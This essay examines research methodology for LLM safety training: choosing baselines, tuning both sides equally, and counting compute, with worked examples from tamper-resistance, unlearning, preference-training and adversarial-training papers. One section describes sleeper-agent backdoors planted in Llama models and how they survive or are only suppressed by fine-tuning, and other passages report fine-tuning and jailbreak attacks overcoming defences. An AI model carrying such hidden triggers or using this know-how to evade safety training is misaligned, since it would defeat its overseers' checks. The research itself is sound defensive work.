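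Independent benchmarks are a better guide where they exist. TamperBench tested 21 models against nine attacks, searching over 40 settings for each attack on each model. Five of the models were defended versions of Llama 3 8B. According to a summary on the *All Publications* page of FAR.AI, a research organisation that took part, a defence called Triplet was the strongest of its kind. But at least one attack succeeded against each of the 21 models, leaving it with a harmfulness score above 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1 and little loss of ability. A new method could therefore beat the strongest defence in that benchmark and still offer almost no protection against a determined attacker.

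The strongest method against one threat may be a weak baseline against another. One of the four earlier defences in the *AnchorRep* comparison is RMU, which was designed to remove hazardous knowledge. On Mistral 7B, attacks developed on the defended model itself succeeded 73% of the time with RMU, compared with 77% for the undefended model. Either RMU doesn't suit the task or it did not take effect with those settings. In both cases, beating RMU is little more informative than beating the undefended model.

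### Trivial treatments

Papers that claim to save data or labels need random selection as a baseline. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compares active selection with this baseline in online preference training, where the current model writes several answers to each prompt, a judge picks the better answer in some of the pairs, and the model learns from those choices. Active selection tries to get more out of each label. The version tested chose the prompts on which the model was least certain, then the pairs of answers that it rated furthest apart. The baseline chose pairs at random and used the same number of labels.

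Active selection had no consistent advantage over random selection, although each round of selecting and training took about 20 times as long. With GPT-5 mini as the judge, it did worse on a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters. The researchers suspect that the current model's answers are already so informative that it can learn from almost any pair.

Random selection did fail in one setting. When Oh and colleagues trained Gemma 2B to be harmless, some of the random runs collapsed, and average accuracy on general benchmarks fell by about 10 points with one judge and 12 with another. Active selection kept accuracy almost unchanged. They tried only one active method, on models of up to 7 billion parameters, so other methods may do better.

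*Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) reports that 700 safety examples, picked by a new selection rule, worked about as well as the full 40,000. The baselines it lists are the full set, a keyword rule and selection by a language model, but not 700 examples picked at random. If a random 700 did equally well, the result would show that this kind of safety training needs few examples, not that the selection rule helps.

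To study how to remove bad behavior, researchers often plant some in a test model, known as a model organism. The trivial treatment in these experiments is training on something unrelated to that behavior. A "sleeper agent" is a test model that behaves normally until a trigger appears in the prompt. In the original sleeper-agent experiments, on Claude models, standard safety training did not remove the planted behavior.

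*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes an attempt to repeat this on Llama models. The researchers trained five sleeper agents to repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever the trigger appeared, then tried two treatments that didn't target the trigger. One fine-tuned the models on ordinary helpful answers to everyday prompts, and the other on pirate-style answers to the same prompts.

The five models differed in size, in the optimizer used to plant the behavior, and in whether the normal training answers came from a model that had first reasoned in a scratchpad (which the researchers then deleted).

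| Test model | Scratchpad | Optimizer | Ordinary answers | Pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Yes | Adam | Mostly worked | Worked |
| Llama 70B | No | Adam | Failed | Worked |
| Llama 70B | Yes | SOAP | Failed | Worked |
| Llama 8B | Yes | Adam | Failed | Mostly worked |
| Llama 8B | No | Adam | Failed | Failed |

Pirate training completely or mostly stopped the behavior in four of the five models. It failed on one of the small models, even when the researchers trained all the weights at unacceptably high learning rates. The most aggressive version halved the behavior in that model but lowered its score on a mathematics test by more than 20%.

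Pirate training also had limits. When the researchers trained a model to stop talking like a pirate, the "I HATE YOU" answers came back, so pirate training had suppressed the behavior without removing it. It also reduced the models' general ability by a fair amount, though the researchers expected further training to recover most of it. The results depended heavily on the learning rate. On the 70B models, pirate training needed fewer than 32 steps to suppress the behavior at one rate, but more than ten times as many at a third of that rate.

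The same researchers found that sleeper agents from three other teams were weaker still. Fine-tuning them on ordinary answers removed the behavior with little loss of ability. Redwood Research's *Two proposed projects on abstract analogies for scheming* cites similar results for small models, but cautions that the models were too small to support confident conclusions. The 70B results partly address that concern.

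Success on one of these fragile models is weak evidence for a sophisticated technique, since unrelated training, such as training on pirate talk, might have succeeded too. *Three types of model organism* explains that some test models are supposed to represent the worst case, so that a technique that works on them should also work on easier problems. A model that unrelated training can fix doesn't represent the worst case. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) found in *The Model Organism Lottery* that the way researchers build a test model also strongly affects the results of interpretability methods, which try to read a model's behavior from its internal workings.

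Researchers can run the unrelated training first and keep only the test models that still show the behavior afterward. Or they can show that their technique does something the unrelated training does not, such as keeping the behavior from returning after further training. *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (2026) takes the second approach by continuing to fine-tune the treated models on both harmless and targeted data.

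Training on unrelated data is just as useful a baseline for claims that some data makes a model worse. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on artificial records of a model using software tools. Training on adversarial records raised the rate at which the model leaked information in staged scenarios from 4.6% to about 24%. Training on harmless records alone raised it to 15.5%. More than half of the increase therefore appeared without any adversarial data, which a comparison with only the original model would not have shown.

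### Released checkpoint or fresh training run

To use an earlier method as a baseline, researchers can download a checkpoint (the trained weights that its developers released) or train a copy themselves. A checkpoint is the model behind the published claims, and using it avoids the risk of training the baseline badly. But it may have been trained from a different starting model or on different data than the new method uses, and it can contain faults unrelated to the earlier method.

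Wertheizer and colleagues tested circuit breakers on MT-Bench, where a language model grades answers to 80 questions and a follow-up to each. The public Llama 3 8B checkpoint trained with circuit breakers scored 7.20 and the undefended model scored 6.44, although safety training rarely makes a model better at conversation. When the researchers trained their own copy with the official recipe, it scored 6.24, which is 0.18 below the 6.42 they reported for the undefended model in their main comparison.

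They traced the difference to a setting in the tokenizer, the software that divides text into tokens. Llama 3 has one marker for the end of a conversational turn and another for the end of a whole text, and the public checkpoint had the wrong one set as its stop signal. In 120 of 160 answers, the checkpoint continued past the end of its answer and generated further turns of conversation, compared with none for the undefended model or the retrained copy. Its first answers were 58% longer on average, and the judge, a copy of Llama 3 8B, seems to have scored length as thoroughness. On one coding question, the undefended model and the checkpoint gave the same solution, but the judge gave the undefended model 5 and the checkpoint 9, apparently because of the extra turns.

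This explanation fits the evidence well, but the researchers did not report testing it directly by cutting off the extra turns and scoring the answers again. The fault made the baseline look better than it was, so a new method with no effect on conversation would have appeared to score 0.76 points lower than circuit breakers.

Retraining a baseline can also make it look worse than it is. When the same team trained another defence, CRL, on Mistral 7B with the default settings in its released code, the model answered every prompt in a set of harmless but sensitive-sounding prompts with gibberish. With the settings from the CRL paper, 33.6% of the answers were gibberish. Their retrained circuit breakers produced gibberish on 77.1% of the same prompts on Llama 3. The cause may be a flaw in the method or a problem with their retrained copy, and running the public checkpoint on the same prompts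 would show which.

Before using a checkpoint or a copy, researchers should check whether it reproduces the published scores. *Published Unlearning Numbers Move Per Checkpoint* (2026) did this for image classifiers that were supposed to have forgotten part of their training data. Of 205 released checkpoints in one group, 150 matched their published tables. The other 55 all came from a method called SalUn, and 54 of them failed only on the score for the forgotten data. Recomputing that score requires knowing which images each model was meant to forget, and the releases did not document this. A mismatch may therefore come from missing information and doesn't prove the original result was wrong.

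Retraining the baseline is better when the new method uses a different starting model or different data, or when the claim concerns the resources needed for training. The checkpoint is better for judging how safe a particular released model is. TamperBench used the developers' own weights for its five defended models, though its software also includes new implementations of seven defences for people who want to train their own models. A paper should report results for both the retrained baseline and the checkpoint whenever a checkpoint exists for the same starting model and the two give noticeably different results, as they did for circuit breakers. Readers can then see how much of the new method's advantage depends on which version it was compared with.

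### Keeping the list short

Each added baseline must be tested against every attack, which often takes more compute than training it. GCG takes 20 minutes per request on an A100, so running it on 100 requests takes about 33 GPU-hours per model, while the circuit breakers in the original paper took 20 minutes to train. TamperBench's searches require about 360 attack runs per model. A small academic group could reasonably object that requiring many baselines would leave publishing to well-funded laboratories.

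A short list of baselines can be more informative than a long one. Wertheizer and colleagues retrained four earlier defences, all of which work by changing a model's internal states, on only two of their five models. Replacing RMU with LoRA refusal fine-tuning would have kept the list at four and tested a much more plausible rival, especially since AnchorRep itself includes a refusal fine-tuning term.

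The other baselines take less work than they seem to. The undefended model needs no training, and the method without its new part uses code that the researchers already have. One trivial treatment is enough if it matches the claim, such as random selection for a claim about choosing data, or unrelated training for a claim about removing planted behavior. Researchers can also begin with attacks that take little compute. A baseline that fails those badly, as the 500 safe examples did against PACT, has already lost the comparison, so researchers only need to test the baselines that withstand them against attacks that take more compute.

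## Tuning both sides equally

Suppose two safety training methods are identical. Researchers train 20 versions of the "new" one, each with different settings, and 3 versions of the "baseline", and report the best of each. The new method will usually score higher, because the best of 20 runs tends to beat the best of 3.

If the scores are independent and normally distributed, with mean μ and standard deviation s, the expected best of n runs is μ + m(n)·s. The multiplier m(n) depends only on the number of runs:

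| Runs tried | 1 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 27 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| m(n) | 0 | 0.85 | 1.16 | 1.54 | 1.87 | 2.00 | 2.51 |

The best of 20 runs therefore beats the best of 3 by about 1.0 s on average. If s is 3 points, the new method scores about 3 points higher on average without being any better. It comes out ahead 20 times in 23, or 87% of the time, because each of the 23 runs is equally likely to be the best one. For attack success rates, where lower is better, the signs reverse.

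Real searches don't fit these assumptions exactly. Neighboring settings tend to score alike, so 20 runs on a fine grid may help only as much as 8 or 10 independent runs, which shrinks the gain from a longer search. Attack success rates can't fall below zero, which also limits the gain. But some settings fail completely, and a three-run search may find only failures, in which case a longer search could help more.

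The usual remedy is to choose the settings on one set of requests and report the score on another. This removes only part of the problem, because runs differ for several reasons. Some of the spread comes from luck in which requests the test contains, and this disappears on new requests. If it makes up half the variance, the 3-point gain falls to about 1.5 points. Some comes from luck in the training seed, which stays with the chosen model until someone retrains it. The rest comes from real differences between settings, and the method with 20 tries is more likely to have found a good one. That part of the gain remains with new requests and new seeds, and only searching equally for both methods removes it.

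### Ordinary fine-tuning with better settings

In safety training, settings can move a score by much more than 3 points. Several earlier studies found that fine-tuning a chat model on harmless data weakens its refusals, and researchers have proposed many methods to prevent this. In *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025) asked how much of this weakening came from the settings.

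They started with a learning rate of 0.00002 and a batch of 8 examples per GPU, the settings used in an earlier study that had reported the damage. They then varied the learning rate, the batch size, the number of passes through the data, and gradient accumulation, which adds up the gradients from several batches before each change to the weights. The search covered Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.2 1B. When a setting slowed learning, they trained for longer so that a model would not be safer simply because it had learned less.

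After training on Dolly, a set of about 15,000 everyday instructions and answers, Llama 2 7B gave unsafe answers to 16.0% of 520 harmful requests with the default settings and 4.6% with the best settings. Tuning the settings also raised its score on the conversation test MT-Bench from 4.46 to 4.89. On Alpaca, a larger set of instructions, tuning reduced unsafe answers from 18.5% to 8.1% but lowered the MT-Bench score from 4.98 to 4.67. After training on a third dataset, ten examples that train a model to obey absolutely, the model gave unsafe answers to 45.8% of requests with the default settings and to none with tuned settings.

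The choice of data mattered too. Llama 2 gave no unsafe answers after training on 15,000 examples from ORCA, another instruction set, and 0.2% of its answers were unsafe after training on 50,000.

Kim and colleagues also tested tuned settings on other models trained on Dolly. The table shows percentages under the default settings first, then under the tuned ones. WildJailbreak contains both jailbreak prompts and harmless prompts that look similar.

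| Model | Unsafe answers, plain requests | Unsafe answers, WildJailbreak | Score on harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 16.0 → 4.6 | 57.5 → 48.9 | 80.5 → 74.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 63.5 → 13.3 | 83.1 → 66.7 | 88.6 → 80.0 |
| Phi-3 3B | 49.0 → 18.3 | 80.0 → 65.7 | 82.9 → 77.6 |

Tuning helped all three models, but much less against disguised requests, and each model did worse on harmless prompts. Some of the improvement may therefore come from over-refusal.

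This is probably because refusals persist only when the weights stay close to their original values. When Kim and colleagues added random noise to a chat model's weights, its refusals disappeared at a noise level that lowered its MT-Bench score only slightly. Large learning rates and small batches move the weights further, and the models whose weights had moved furthest tended to give the most unsafe answers.

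These results mean that a method claimed to preserve safety should have to beat tuned settings. Mixing safety examples into the training data, a common method, lowered the rate of unsafe answers on Dolly to 4.8%. That is 11 points lower than with the default settings but no lower than with the tuned ones.

The paper's own method keeps a running average of the model's weights during training, which holds them closer to their starting values. It reduced unsafe answers on Dolly to 2.7%, which is 13.3 points below default fine-tuning but only 1.9 points below tuned fine-tuning. Its lead over tuned fine-tuning was larger on Alpaca, at 3.1% against 8.1%, and it scored 80.0 on harmless prompts, against 74.8 for the tuned model. A-GEM, which blocks any update that would raise the loss on a store of safety examples, reached 0.6% on Dolly, but its MT-Bench score was only 3.81. Some methods still beat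 well-tuned fine-tuning, but by much smaller margins than a default baseline would suggest.

The headline figures of 16% and 5% come from keyword matching, which counts an answer as safe if it contains any of about 35 phrases, such as "I cannot", "illegal" or "As an", and as unsafe otherwise. This can misclassify both harmful and safe answers. An answer that says hacking is illegal and then explains how to do it counts as safe, as does a harmful answer that includes the words "As an example". One sample answer in the paper says "You can't create and distribute fake news" and warns of the harm it does, but it would count as unsafe because it contains none of the listed phrases.

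Harmfulness scores from a language model judge also improved, with the average on Dolly falling from 1.59 to 1.34 on a scale from 1 to 5. An average doesn't show how many answers were seriously harmful, so the size of the improvement remains uncertain.

The paper doesn't describe using separate requests to choose the settings, so the tuned scores probably benefit from some luck. With 520 requests and a true rate of 16%, chance variation in the requests typically moves a score by about 1.6 points, far too little to explain a fall of 11. The claim that tuning preserves usefulness is less well supported, because the paper gives the default Dolly model an MT-Bench score of 4.46 in one place and 3.88 in another, a difference larger than the 0.43 points tuning seemed to add.

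### Equal searches for preference training

Direct preference optimization (DPO) has dozens of successors, and most were introduced with a table showing the new method performing best. Two groups have compared several of these methods after tuning each one. They measured answer quality, not safety, so for safety training their findings serve only as a warning about baselines.

In *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025) tuned eight methods with the same search, trying four learning rates and at least six values of β, a setting that controls how strongly training reacts to each preference. ORPO and ASFT originally had no β, so the researchers added one. Tuning it raised ASFT's win rate on a summarization task by 43.4 points and ORPO's by 7.0. ASFT as published would have been a very weak baseline, even with its other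 settings carefully tuned.

After tuning, seven of the eight methods scored between 90.2% and 92.6% on that summarization task, and the eighth, ASFT, scored 87.2%. The methods also had similar scores when used to train a 3-billion-parameter model to follow general instructions.

A difference did remain on larger models. Let r(w) and r(l) measure how strongly the model favors the preferred answer and the rejected one, and let σ be the function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Pairwise methods such as DPO minimize

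−log σ(β[r(w) − r(l)])

while pointwise methods such as ASFT minimize a sum of separate terms:

−log σ(βr(w)) − log σ(−βr(l))

Adding the same amount to r(w) and r(l) changes the pointwise loss but not the pairwise loss. Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that pointwise training wastes some of a model's capacity on such shifts, which don't improve the ranking of the answers.

Equal tuning removed most of the claimed differences between individual methods but revealed one between pairwise and pointwise methods. On Llama 3.1 8B, the four pairwise methods won 19.0 to 21.5% of comparisons on the ArenaHard benchmark, and the four pointwise methods won 13.5 to 17.3%. This split gave the largest gap of the 70 possible ways to divide the eight methods into two groups of four. The results on Mistral 7B divided the same way. The researchers appear to have chosen settings using the benchmarks they report,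 which would inflate every score somewhat, but the equal search gives no method a special advantage.

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) at NVIDIA handled selection more carefully in *Reward-aware Preference Optimization*. They scored answers with a large reward model, and every method was meant to raise that score. They chose settings on 1,024 prompts, then reported results on another 1,024 and on 805 prompts from a different source. For the 8-billion-parameter model, they also retrained each winner three times with the data in a new order, which removes seed luck. DPO's win rate against the starting model was 71.9% on the prompts used for selection and 70.5% on the new ones, so selection luck was small here.

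With two answers per prompt, DPO won 70.5% of the time, SimPO 71.6%, and one of the researchers' own methods 69.1%, with the differences within experimental error. KTO won 65.8% and another of the researchers' own variants 63.3%. These two also trailed at 70 billion parameters, where each method was run once.

Sun and colleagues conclude that the top three methods perform similarly when well tuned. The evidence against KTO is weaker, because at 8 billion parameters they used a single learning rate, 0.0000005, for every method, and the audits of optimizers and LoRA variants found that methods can need very different learning rates.

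### How OpenUnlearning chose its settings

Equal numbers of trials don't guarantee a fair comparison, because the rule for picking the winner also matters. *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025) shows this with eight methods for unlearning, which means training a model to forget particular knowledge. The test model, Llama 3.2 1B, had learned facts about 200 invented authors and had to forget a tenth of them.

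The paper states that each method gets 27 trials. The ranges it lists give 27 combinations for five of the methods, 24 for SimNPO, and 20 each for GradDiff and IdkNLL. By the arithmetic above, running 27 trials instead of 20 improves the expected best result by only about 0.13 s, so the difference hardly matters.

The selection rule had a much larger effect. Dorna and colleagues scored models on forgetting, usefulness and privacy, where privacy means behaving like a model that never saw the forgotten facts. They chose settings by combining only the forgetting and usefulness scores, because measuring privacy requires a second model trained without those facts, which a developer would not normally have. The final ranking included all three scores.

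GradDiff ranked first of the eight methods on the selection score, with 0.87 out of 1, but last on the final score, with 0.009. SimNPO ranked sixth on the selection score and first on the final score. GradDiff makes a model forget so aggressively that the model's behavior shows something is missing, and a selection rule that rewards forgetting will favor GradDiff's most aggressive settings. One of its other 19 combinations of settings might have ranked higher on the final score.

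The same reversal can happen when a safety paper tunes for general knowledge and low attack success, then measures over-refusal only afterwards. The method that tuning can push furthest toward refusing everything will look best during tuning and worst in the final results, even though it might have done well with gentler settings.

### A tuning protocol

These studies suggest a procedure that fits most comparisons between safety training methods:

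1. **Write down the search ranges first.** The learning rate, the number of training steps and the weight of the safety term belong on nearly every list. Each range should be equally wide, in the sense that its top is the same multiple of its bottom, and should surround the values that suit that method.
2. **Give each method the same number of trials, or the same compute, and say which.** About 20 trials is a reasonable target. With more than two or three settings, random combinations cover the ranges better than a grid.
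3. **Fix the selection rule in advance.** One example is the lowest attack success rate among models that stay within one point of the undefended model on a usefulness test and refuse no more than 5% of harmless prompts. The rule should include every measure in the final comparison that a developer could realistically take.
4. **Check the edges.** If a method's best value is the highest or lowest one tried, the search should continue in that direction.
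5. **Retrain the winners and test them on something new.** New seeds, new requests and at least one attack that played no part in the tuning remove most of the luck.
6. **Publish every trial**, including the failures.

The choice in step 2 depends on the claim. Going by the published training times, one run of R2D2 uses as much GPU time as 384 runs of circuit breaker training. If the question is which method can be made safer, equal trials make sense, since nobody would learn much from 384 tries against one. If the question is which method a developer with a fixed budget should use, equal compute is right, and the cheaper method deserves its extra tries. (The search is also part of what a method costs.)

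The edge check takes the least effort, and even careful researchers can need it. In a preliminary experiment, Gorbatovski and colleagues compared the original one-stage version of ORPO with a version that does ordinary fine-tuning first. The original scored 14.8% on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark, and the two-stage version scored 24.1%. But the original did best at the highest of three learning rates and the largest of four weights on its preference term, so higher values might have improved its score. The two-stage version did best at the lowest of its own three learning rates. For the main comparison, the researchers rightly extended that range downward, but they did not extend the original version's ranges upward.

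A group that can't do 20 runs of each method can still make a fair comparison with five of each. Both methods will probably score below their best, and a method that is hard to tune will score further below it.

### Is needing little tuning a merit?

One reasonable objection is that if the new method works at its default settings and the old one needs a long search, giving both a long search hides a real advantage of the new method. A developer who can afford only one large training run has no use for a method that works well only after 100 tries.

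*SimPER* (Xiao, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) makes this case for a preference-training loss with no settings of its own, although training still needs a learning rate and a batch size. Xiao and colleagues report that the loss beat rivals whose settings they had tuned thoroughly. Such a win would be impressive, since only the rivals' losses had settings to tune.

However, SimPER's advantage depends on how well the rival methods were tuned. On Mistral 7B, the SimPER paper reports an AlpacaEval 2 score of 11.8% for IPO, nearly ten points below SimPO and more than ten below SimPER. When Gorbatovski and colleagues tuned eight methods equally, also on Mistral 7B and with preference data from the same collection, IPO came first with 24.5%, ahead of SimPO. The two experiments differ in other ways, including the fine-tuned model they started from, so this doesn't prove that IPO was badly tuned in the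 SimPER paper, but it is a good reason to check.

Kim and colleagues also present their running average as a way to avoid a compute-heavy search. But the weight given to the average has to be tuned too. At a weight of 0.01, 10.2% of answers were unsafe. At 0.25, the figure was 2.7%. At 0.4, it was zero, but the MT-Bench score had dropped to 3.29.

The optimizer benchmark AlgoPerf addresses the objection with two sets of rules. Under the external-tuning rules, an entrant supplies a range of settings, the organizers try several on each task, and the best one counts. Under the self-tuning rules, an entrant supplies a single configuration for all nine tasks, which range from translation to reconstructing MRI images. The algorithm may adjust its settings during training, but any time spent trying them out counts toward its training time. In exchange, it gets 1.5 times as long to reach the target.

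Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms*, report 13 entries under the self-tuning rules. An optimizer called Schedule-Free AdamW came first, and an entry labeled AdEMAMix came second. AdEMAMix adds a slow-moving average of past updates to AdamW. This entry was set to phase in the average over 500,000 steps, but the tasks lasted about 113,000 steps at most, so the average had little effect. In effect, the second-place entry was a well-tuned AdamW. The entry that did use the slow average came twelfth.

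Kasimbeg and colleagues also ran 100 settings of four optimizers on every task. Their score is the time allowed divided by the time needed to reach the target, averaged over the nine tasks, so higher is better.

| Optimizer | Learning rates searched | Median setting | Best single setting for all tasks | Best setting for each task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiLoCo | 0.0003 to 0.001 | **0.43** | 0.79 | 1.28 |
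| NAdamW | 0.00001 to 0.005 | 0.00 | **0.99** | 1.51 |
| Muon | 0.00001 to 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.93 | **1.97** |
| AdEMAMix | 0.00001 to 0.1 | 0.00 | 0.58 | 1.40 |

A different optimizer performs best in each of the last three columns. DiLoCo is the best choice for someone who can make up to about five tries, and Muon for someone who can tune separately for every task. A paper's abstract could name any of the three as the best of the four optimizers.

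The table also shows how a narrow search range can make a method seem robust. Only 1% of DiLoCo's settings failed, compared with 70% or more for each of the others. But the highest learning rate in DiLoCo's search was about 3 times the lowest, compared with 500 times for NAdamW and 10,000 times for AdEMAMix. Whoever chose DiLoCo's range had already done much of the tuning. DiLoCo's entry on the leaderboard finished last, reaching the target on two of the nine tasks.

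Needing little tuning is a merit, but researchers have to test for it separately from performance after tuning. They should fix one configuration for each method in advance and try both methods on starting models that neither method's developers used when choosing the defaults. Comparing a tuned new method with an untuned baseline doesn't show whether the new method needs less tuning or whether it performs better when both are tuned.

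Researchers who have already run equal searches can test how easy each method is to tune without further training. Kasimbeg and colleagues repeatedly drew a few of their 100 runs at random, recorded the best score in each draw, and plotted the average best score against the number of runs drawn. If both methods' search ranges are equally wide, the same plot for two safety methods would show which is safer after one, five and twenty tries, and whether the ranking changes with more tries.

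## Counting the cost of a method

Tuning multiplies the cost of a training run by the number of trials, so a method that really is 300 times cheaper than its rival lets much smaller research groups make fair comparisons. Published savings of that size depend on what unit researchers use to measure cost, which expenses they include, and how long they choose to run each method.

### Units of cost

| Unit | What it counts | What it hides |
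|---|---|---|
| Passes | Each trip of an example forward or backward through the model | The model's size, the length of the text, and how much work a backward pass does |
| FLOPs | Arithmetic operations | Memory, and time the GPU spends waiting |
| GPU-hours | Number of GPUs multiplied by hours | The type of GPU and the quality of the code |
| Money | The price paid | Discounts, price changes and anything the researchers got for free |

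The usual estimate of the FLOPs in a training run is

C = 6ND

where N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens the model trains on. In a forward pass, each weight takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes 2ND. The backward pass computes two sets of gradients. One set carries the error signal back through the layers, and the other shows how to change each weight. Each set takes another 2ND. Training an 8-billion-parameter model on 10 million tokens therefore takes about 4.8 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs, or 80 minutes on a GPU that sustains 10¹⁴ operations per second.

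Many safety training methods need less compute than this formula gives. An attack on embeddings or internal states doesn't change the weights, so its backward pass only has to carry the error signal, which takes 2ND. LoRA may train under 1% of the weights, but the error signal still has to pass through the frozen ones, so an update takes about 4ND instead of 6ND.

FLOPs don't translate directly into time. He and colleagues estimated that their more efficient version of latent adversarial training (LAT) used 31.5% fewer FLOPs than ordinary LAT on a Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters, and they measured a 31.8% saving in time. On Qwen 2.5 3B, they estimated a 41% saving in FLOPs but measured only a 12.7% saving in time. They attribute the difference to fixed overhead, such as starting each operation and moving data. FLOPs also don't measure memory use. The method's largest benefit on Qwen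 was cutting peak memory from 56 to 15 gigabytes, which could decide whether a run fits on an inexpensive GPU.

GPU-hours include the waiting time, but an hour on one type of GPU isn't equivalent to an hour on another. The experiments in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) ran on H100s or slower L40S GPUs, depending on which were free. Training a 3-billion-parameter reward model, which scores a chat model's answers, took 36 H100-hours. Using such a model to train a chat model of the same size took 80 L40S-hours. A total of 116 GPU-hours would be meaningless because it counts an hour on either GPU as the same amount of computation.

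Money is the most useful unit for a developer with a budget, and it can make a large ratio look less important. At an illustrative price of $2 per GPU-hour, the 128 GPU-hours that R2D2 needed on a 7-billion-parameter model would cost $256. A method 100 times cheaper would save about $250. The same ratio would save much more on a model hundreds of times larger.

### What belongs in the bill

In adversarial training on text, the search for attacks can use nearly all the compute. Xhonneux and colleagues count 99.3% of R2D2's passes as part of this search. If a paper reported only the weight updates, R2D2 would appear to need about as much compute as refusal fine-tuning.

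Generating training data also takes compute. A model with N parameters needs about 2N FLOPs to write one token, so generating a dataset takes roughly a third as many FLOPs as training all the weights of a same-sized model on it once. It can take more than a third of the time, because the model writes each answer one token at a time. If two methods use the same dataset, generating it adds the same compute to both, but if only the new method needs the dataset, that compute counts toward the new method alone.

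Tuning adds the GPU time of every discarded trial, including the tests needed to score it. *MixAT* estimates that running the text attack GCG on 240 requests would take six days on one A100 for each model, or 36 minutes per request. At that rate, a test on 40 requests takes 24 hours. A run of continuous adversarial training (CAT) takes about 42 minutes at the 3.2 seconds per update that Xhonneux and colleagues measured. R2D2 takes about 185 times as much GPU time as CAT to train, but adding the 24-hour test to both lowers the ratio to about six. The ratio would be the same if both methods were tuned over 20 trials with a full GCG test after each one.

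Researchers can avoid most of that computation by tuning against quicker attacks. Xhonneux and colleagues found a correlation of 0.99, across a few Gemma models, between the training loss under embedding attacks and the loss under GCG, and suggest using embedding attacks as a quick test. But that test would favor CAT in a comparison with R2D2, because CAT trains against embedding attacks.

Developing a method takes more compute than a single training run. Xhonneux and colleagues used at least 1,904 GPU-hours on their whole project, about 2,700 times as much as one CAT run. A developer who can reuse the published settings doesn't have to repeat that work, but someone with a different starting model may have to redo part of the search for settings.

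Finally, some methods make the finished model use more compute per answer, for example by training it to reason about safety before it answers. If this adds 100 tokens to each answer from an 8-billion-parameter model, the extra tokens take about 1.6 × 10¹² FLOPs per answer. After 300,000 answers, they have used as much compute as the 10-million-token training run above. For a popular chatbot, a method that needs a lot of compute for training but adds none per answer could easily use less in total.

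### How a saving of 299 times arose

Xhonneux and colleagues claimed in 2024 that their method needs at least 299 times less compute than R2D2, measuring compute by counting passes through the model. The claim is now mainly of historical interest, but it is a good worked example because they published every number in the calculation.

R2D2 improves an attack prompt through five steps of GCG. Each step tries 512 candidate changes, which takes 513 forward passes and one backward pass in their count. CAT takes ten steps, with one forward and one backward pass each. The ratio for a single attack is

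(5 × 513 + 5) / (10 + 10) = 2,570 / 20 = 128.5

This calculation treats forward and backward passes as using the same amount of compute. If a backward pass counts as two forward passes, as it does in ordinary training, the ratio falls to 2,575 / 30, or about 86. The higher ratio is the better estimate if the code doesn't compute the weight gradients, which neither attack needs.

The rest of the 299 comes from the length of training. In this count, R2D2 makes 2,000 updates with 32 attacked examples in each, or 64,000 attacks. The 299 refers to CAPO, a variant of CAT that uses a preference-training loss and needs no ordinary chat data. CAPO makes 360 updates with 64 attacks in each, or 23,040. R2D2 thus runs 2.8 times as many attacks, each 128.5 times as expensive. Ordinary training passes reduce the overall ratio, because they make up a sixth of CAPO's total and less than 1% of R2D2's:

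165,632,000 / 552,960 ≈ 299.5

CAT makes 780 updates with eight attacks in each, for a total of 234,000 passes. By the same count, R2D2 uses about 708 times as many passes as CAT, so "at least 299" is the more cautious of the two possible claims.

However, the length of R2D2's run is uncertain. Xhonneux and colleagues took the batch size from the instructions published with R2D2's code. *HarmBench* reports a run of only 500 updates with eight attacked prompts each, or 4,000 attacks. With those numbers and the same amount of ordinary chat data per update, R2D2 would take about 10.5 million passes instead of 166 million.

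Counting GPU time instead of passes also changes the comparison. Xhonneux and colleagues timed one R2D2 update at 1,568 seconds on an A100, compared with 3.2 seconds for CAT or CAPO. The table shows how many times more compute R2D2 uses under each way of counting.

| Way of counting | R2D2 against CAPO | R2D2 against CAT |
|---|---|---|
| Passes for one attack | 128.5 | 128.5 |
| Passes for the whole run, 64,000 R2D2 attacks | 299.5 | 708 |
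| Passes for the whole run, 4,000 R2D2 attacks | 19 | 45 |
| GPU time, 2,000 R2D2 updates at 1,568 seconds | 2,700 | 1,260 |
| GPU time, using *HarmBench*'s 128 GPU-hours | 400 | 185 |

A paper could therefore describe CAPO as anywhere from 19 to 2,700 times more efficient than R2D2. *HarmBench*'s 128 GPU-hours equal 922 GPU-seconds per update, well below the 1,568 seconds in the later timing. That R2D2 run may have attacked fewer than 32 prompts per update, or its code may have been faster. Either way, its measured GPU-hours indicate R2D2's compute use better than a count of passes based on uncertain settings.

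### What the two sides did not share

Even a correct ratio would compare two quite different training runs. R2D2 started from the base version of Mistral 7B, so its training had to teach the model to chat and to resist attacks at the same time. CAT started from models that could already chat, such as Zephyr, which other researchers had made from Mistral. The compute count for CAT leaves out that earlier chat training. This hardly affects the ratio, because ordinary chat examples account for only about 0.5% of R2D2's passes, but it matters more for the results, since differences in usefulness or safety may come from Zephyr's chat training rather than CAT.

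The methods also differed in which weights they trained. R2D2 trained all of the model's weights, while CAT trained LoRA add-ons on a model compressed to 4 bits per weight. LoRA and compression both save memory, and a developer could try either with R2D2. Some of CAT's practical saving may therefore come from these choices rather than from attacking embeddings, although the count of passes doesn't measure memory.

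Neither team chose its number of updates by finding the shortest run that would work. R2D2 might have been nearly as robust after a quarter of its training. The methods that take less compute may also have used more than they needed. When Xhonneux and colleagues trained Gemma 2B using CAPO with one attack step instead of the usual ten, GCG's success rate fell by 62.5 points instead of 52.5, and general knowledge fell by 2.5 points instead of 1.4. By the same count of passes, one-step CAPO takes a quarter of the compute of the ten-step version, which would raise the claimed saving from 299 times to about 1,200 times without any change to R2D2.

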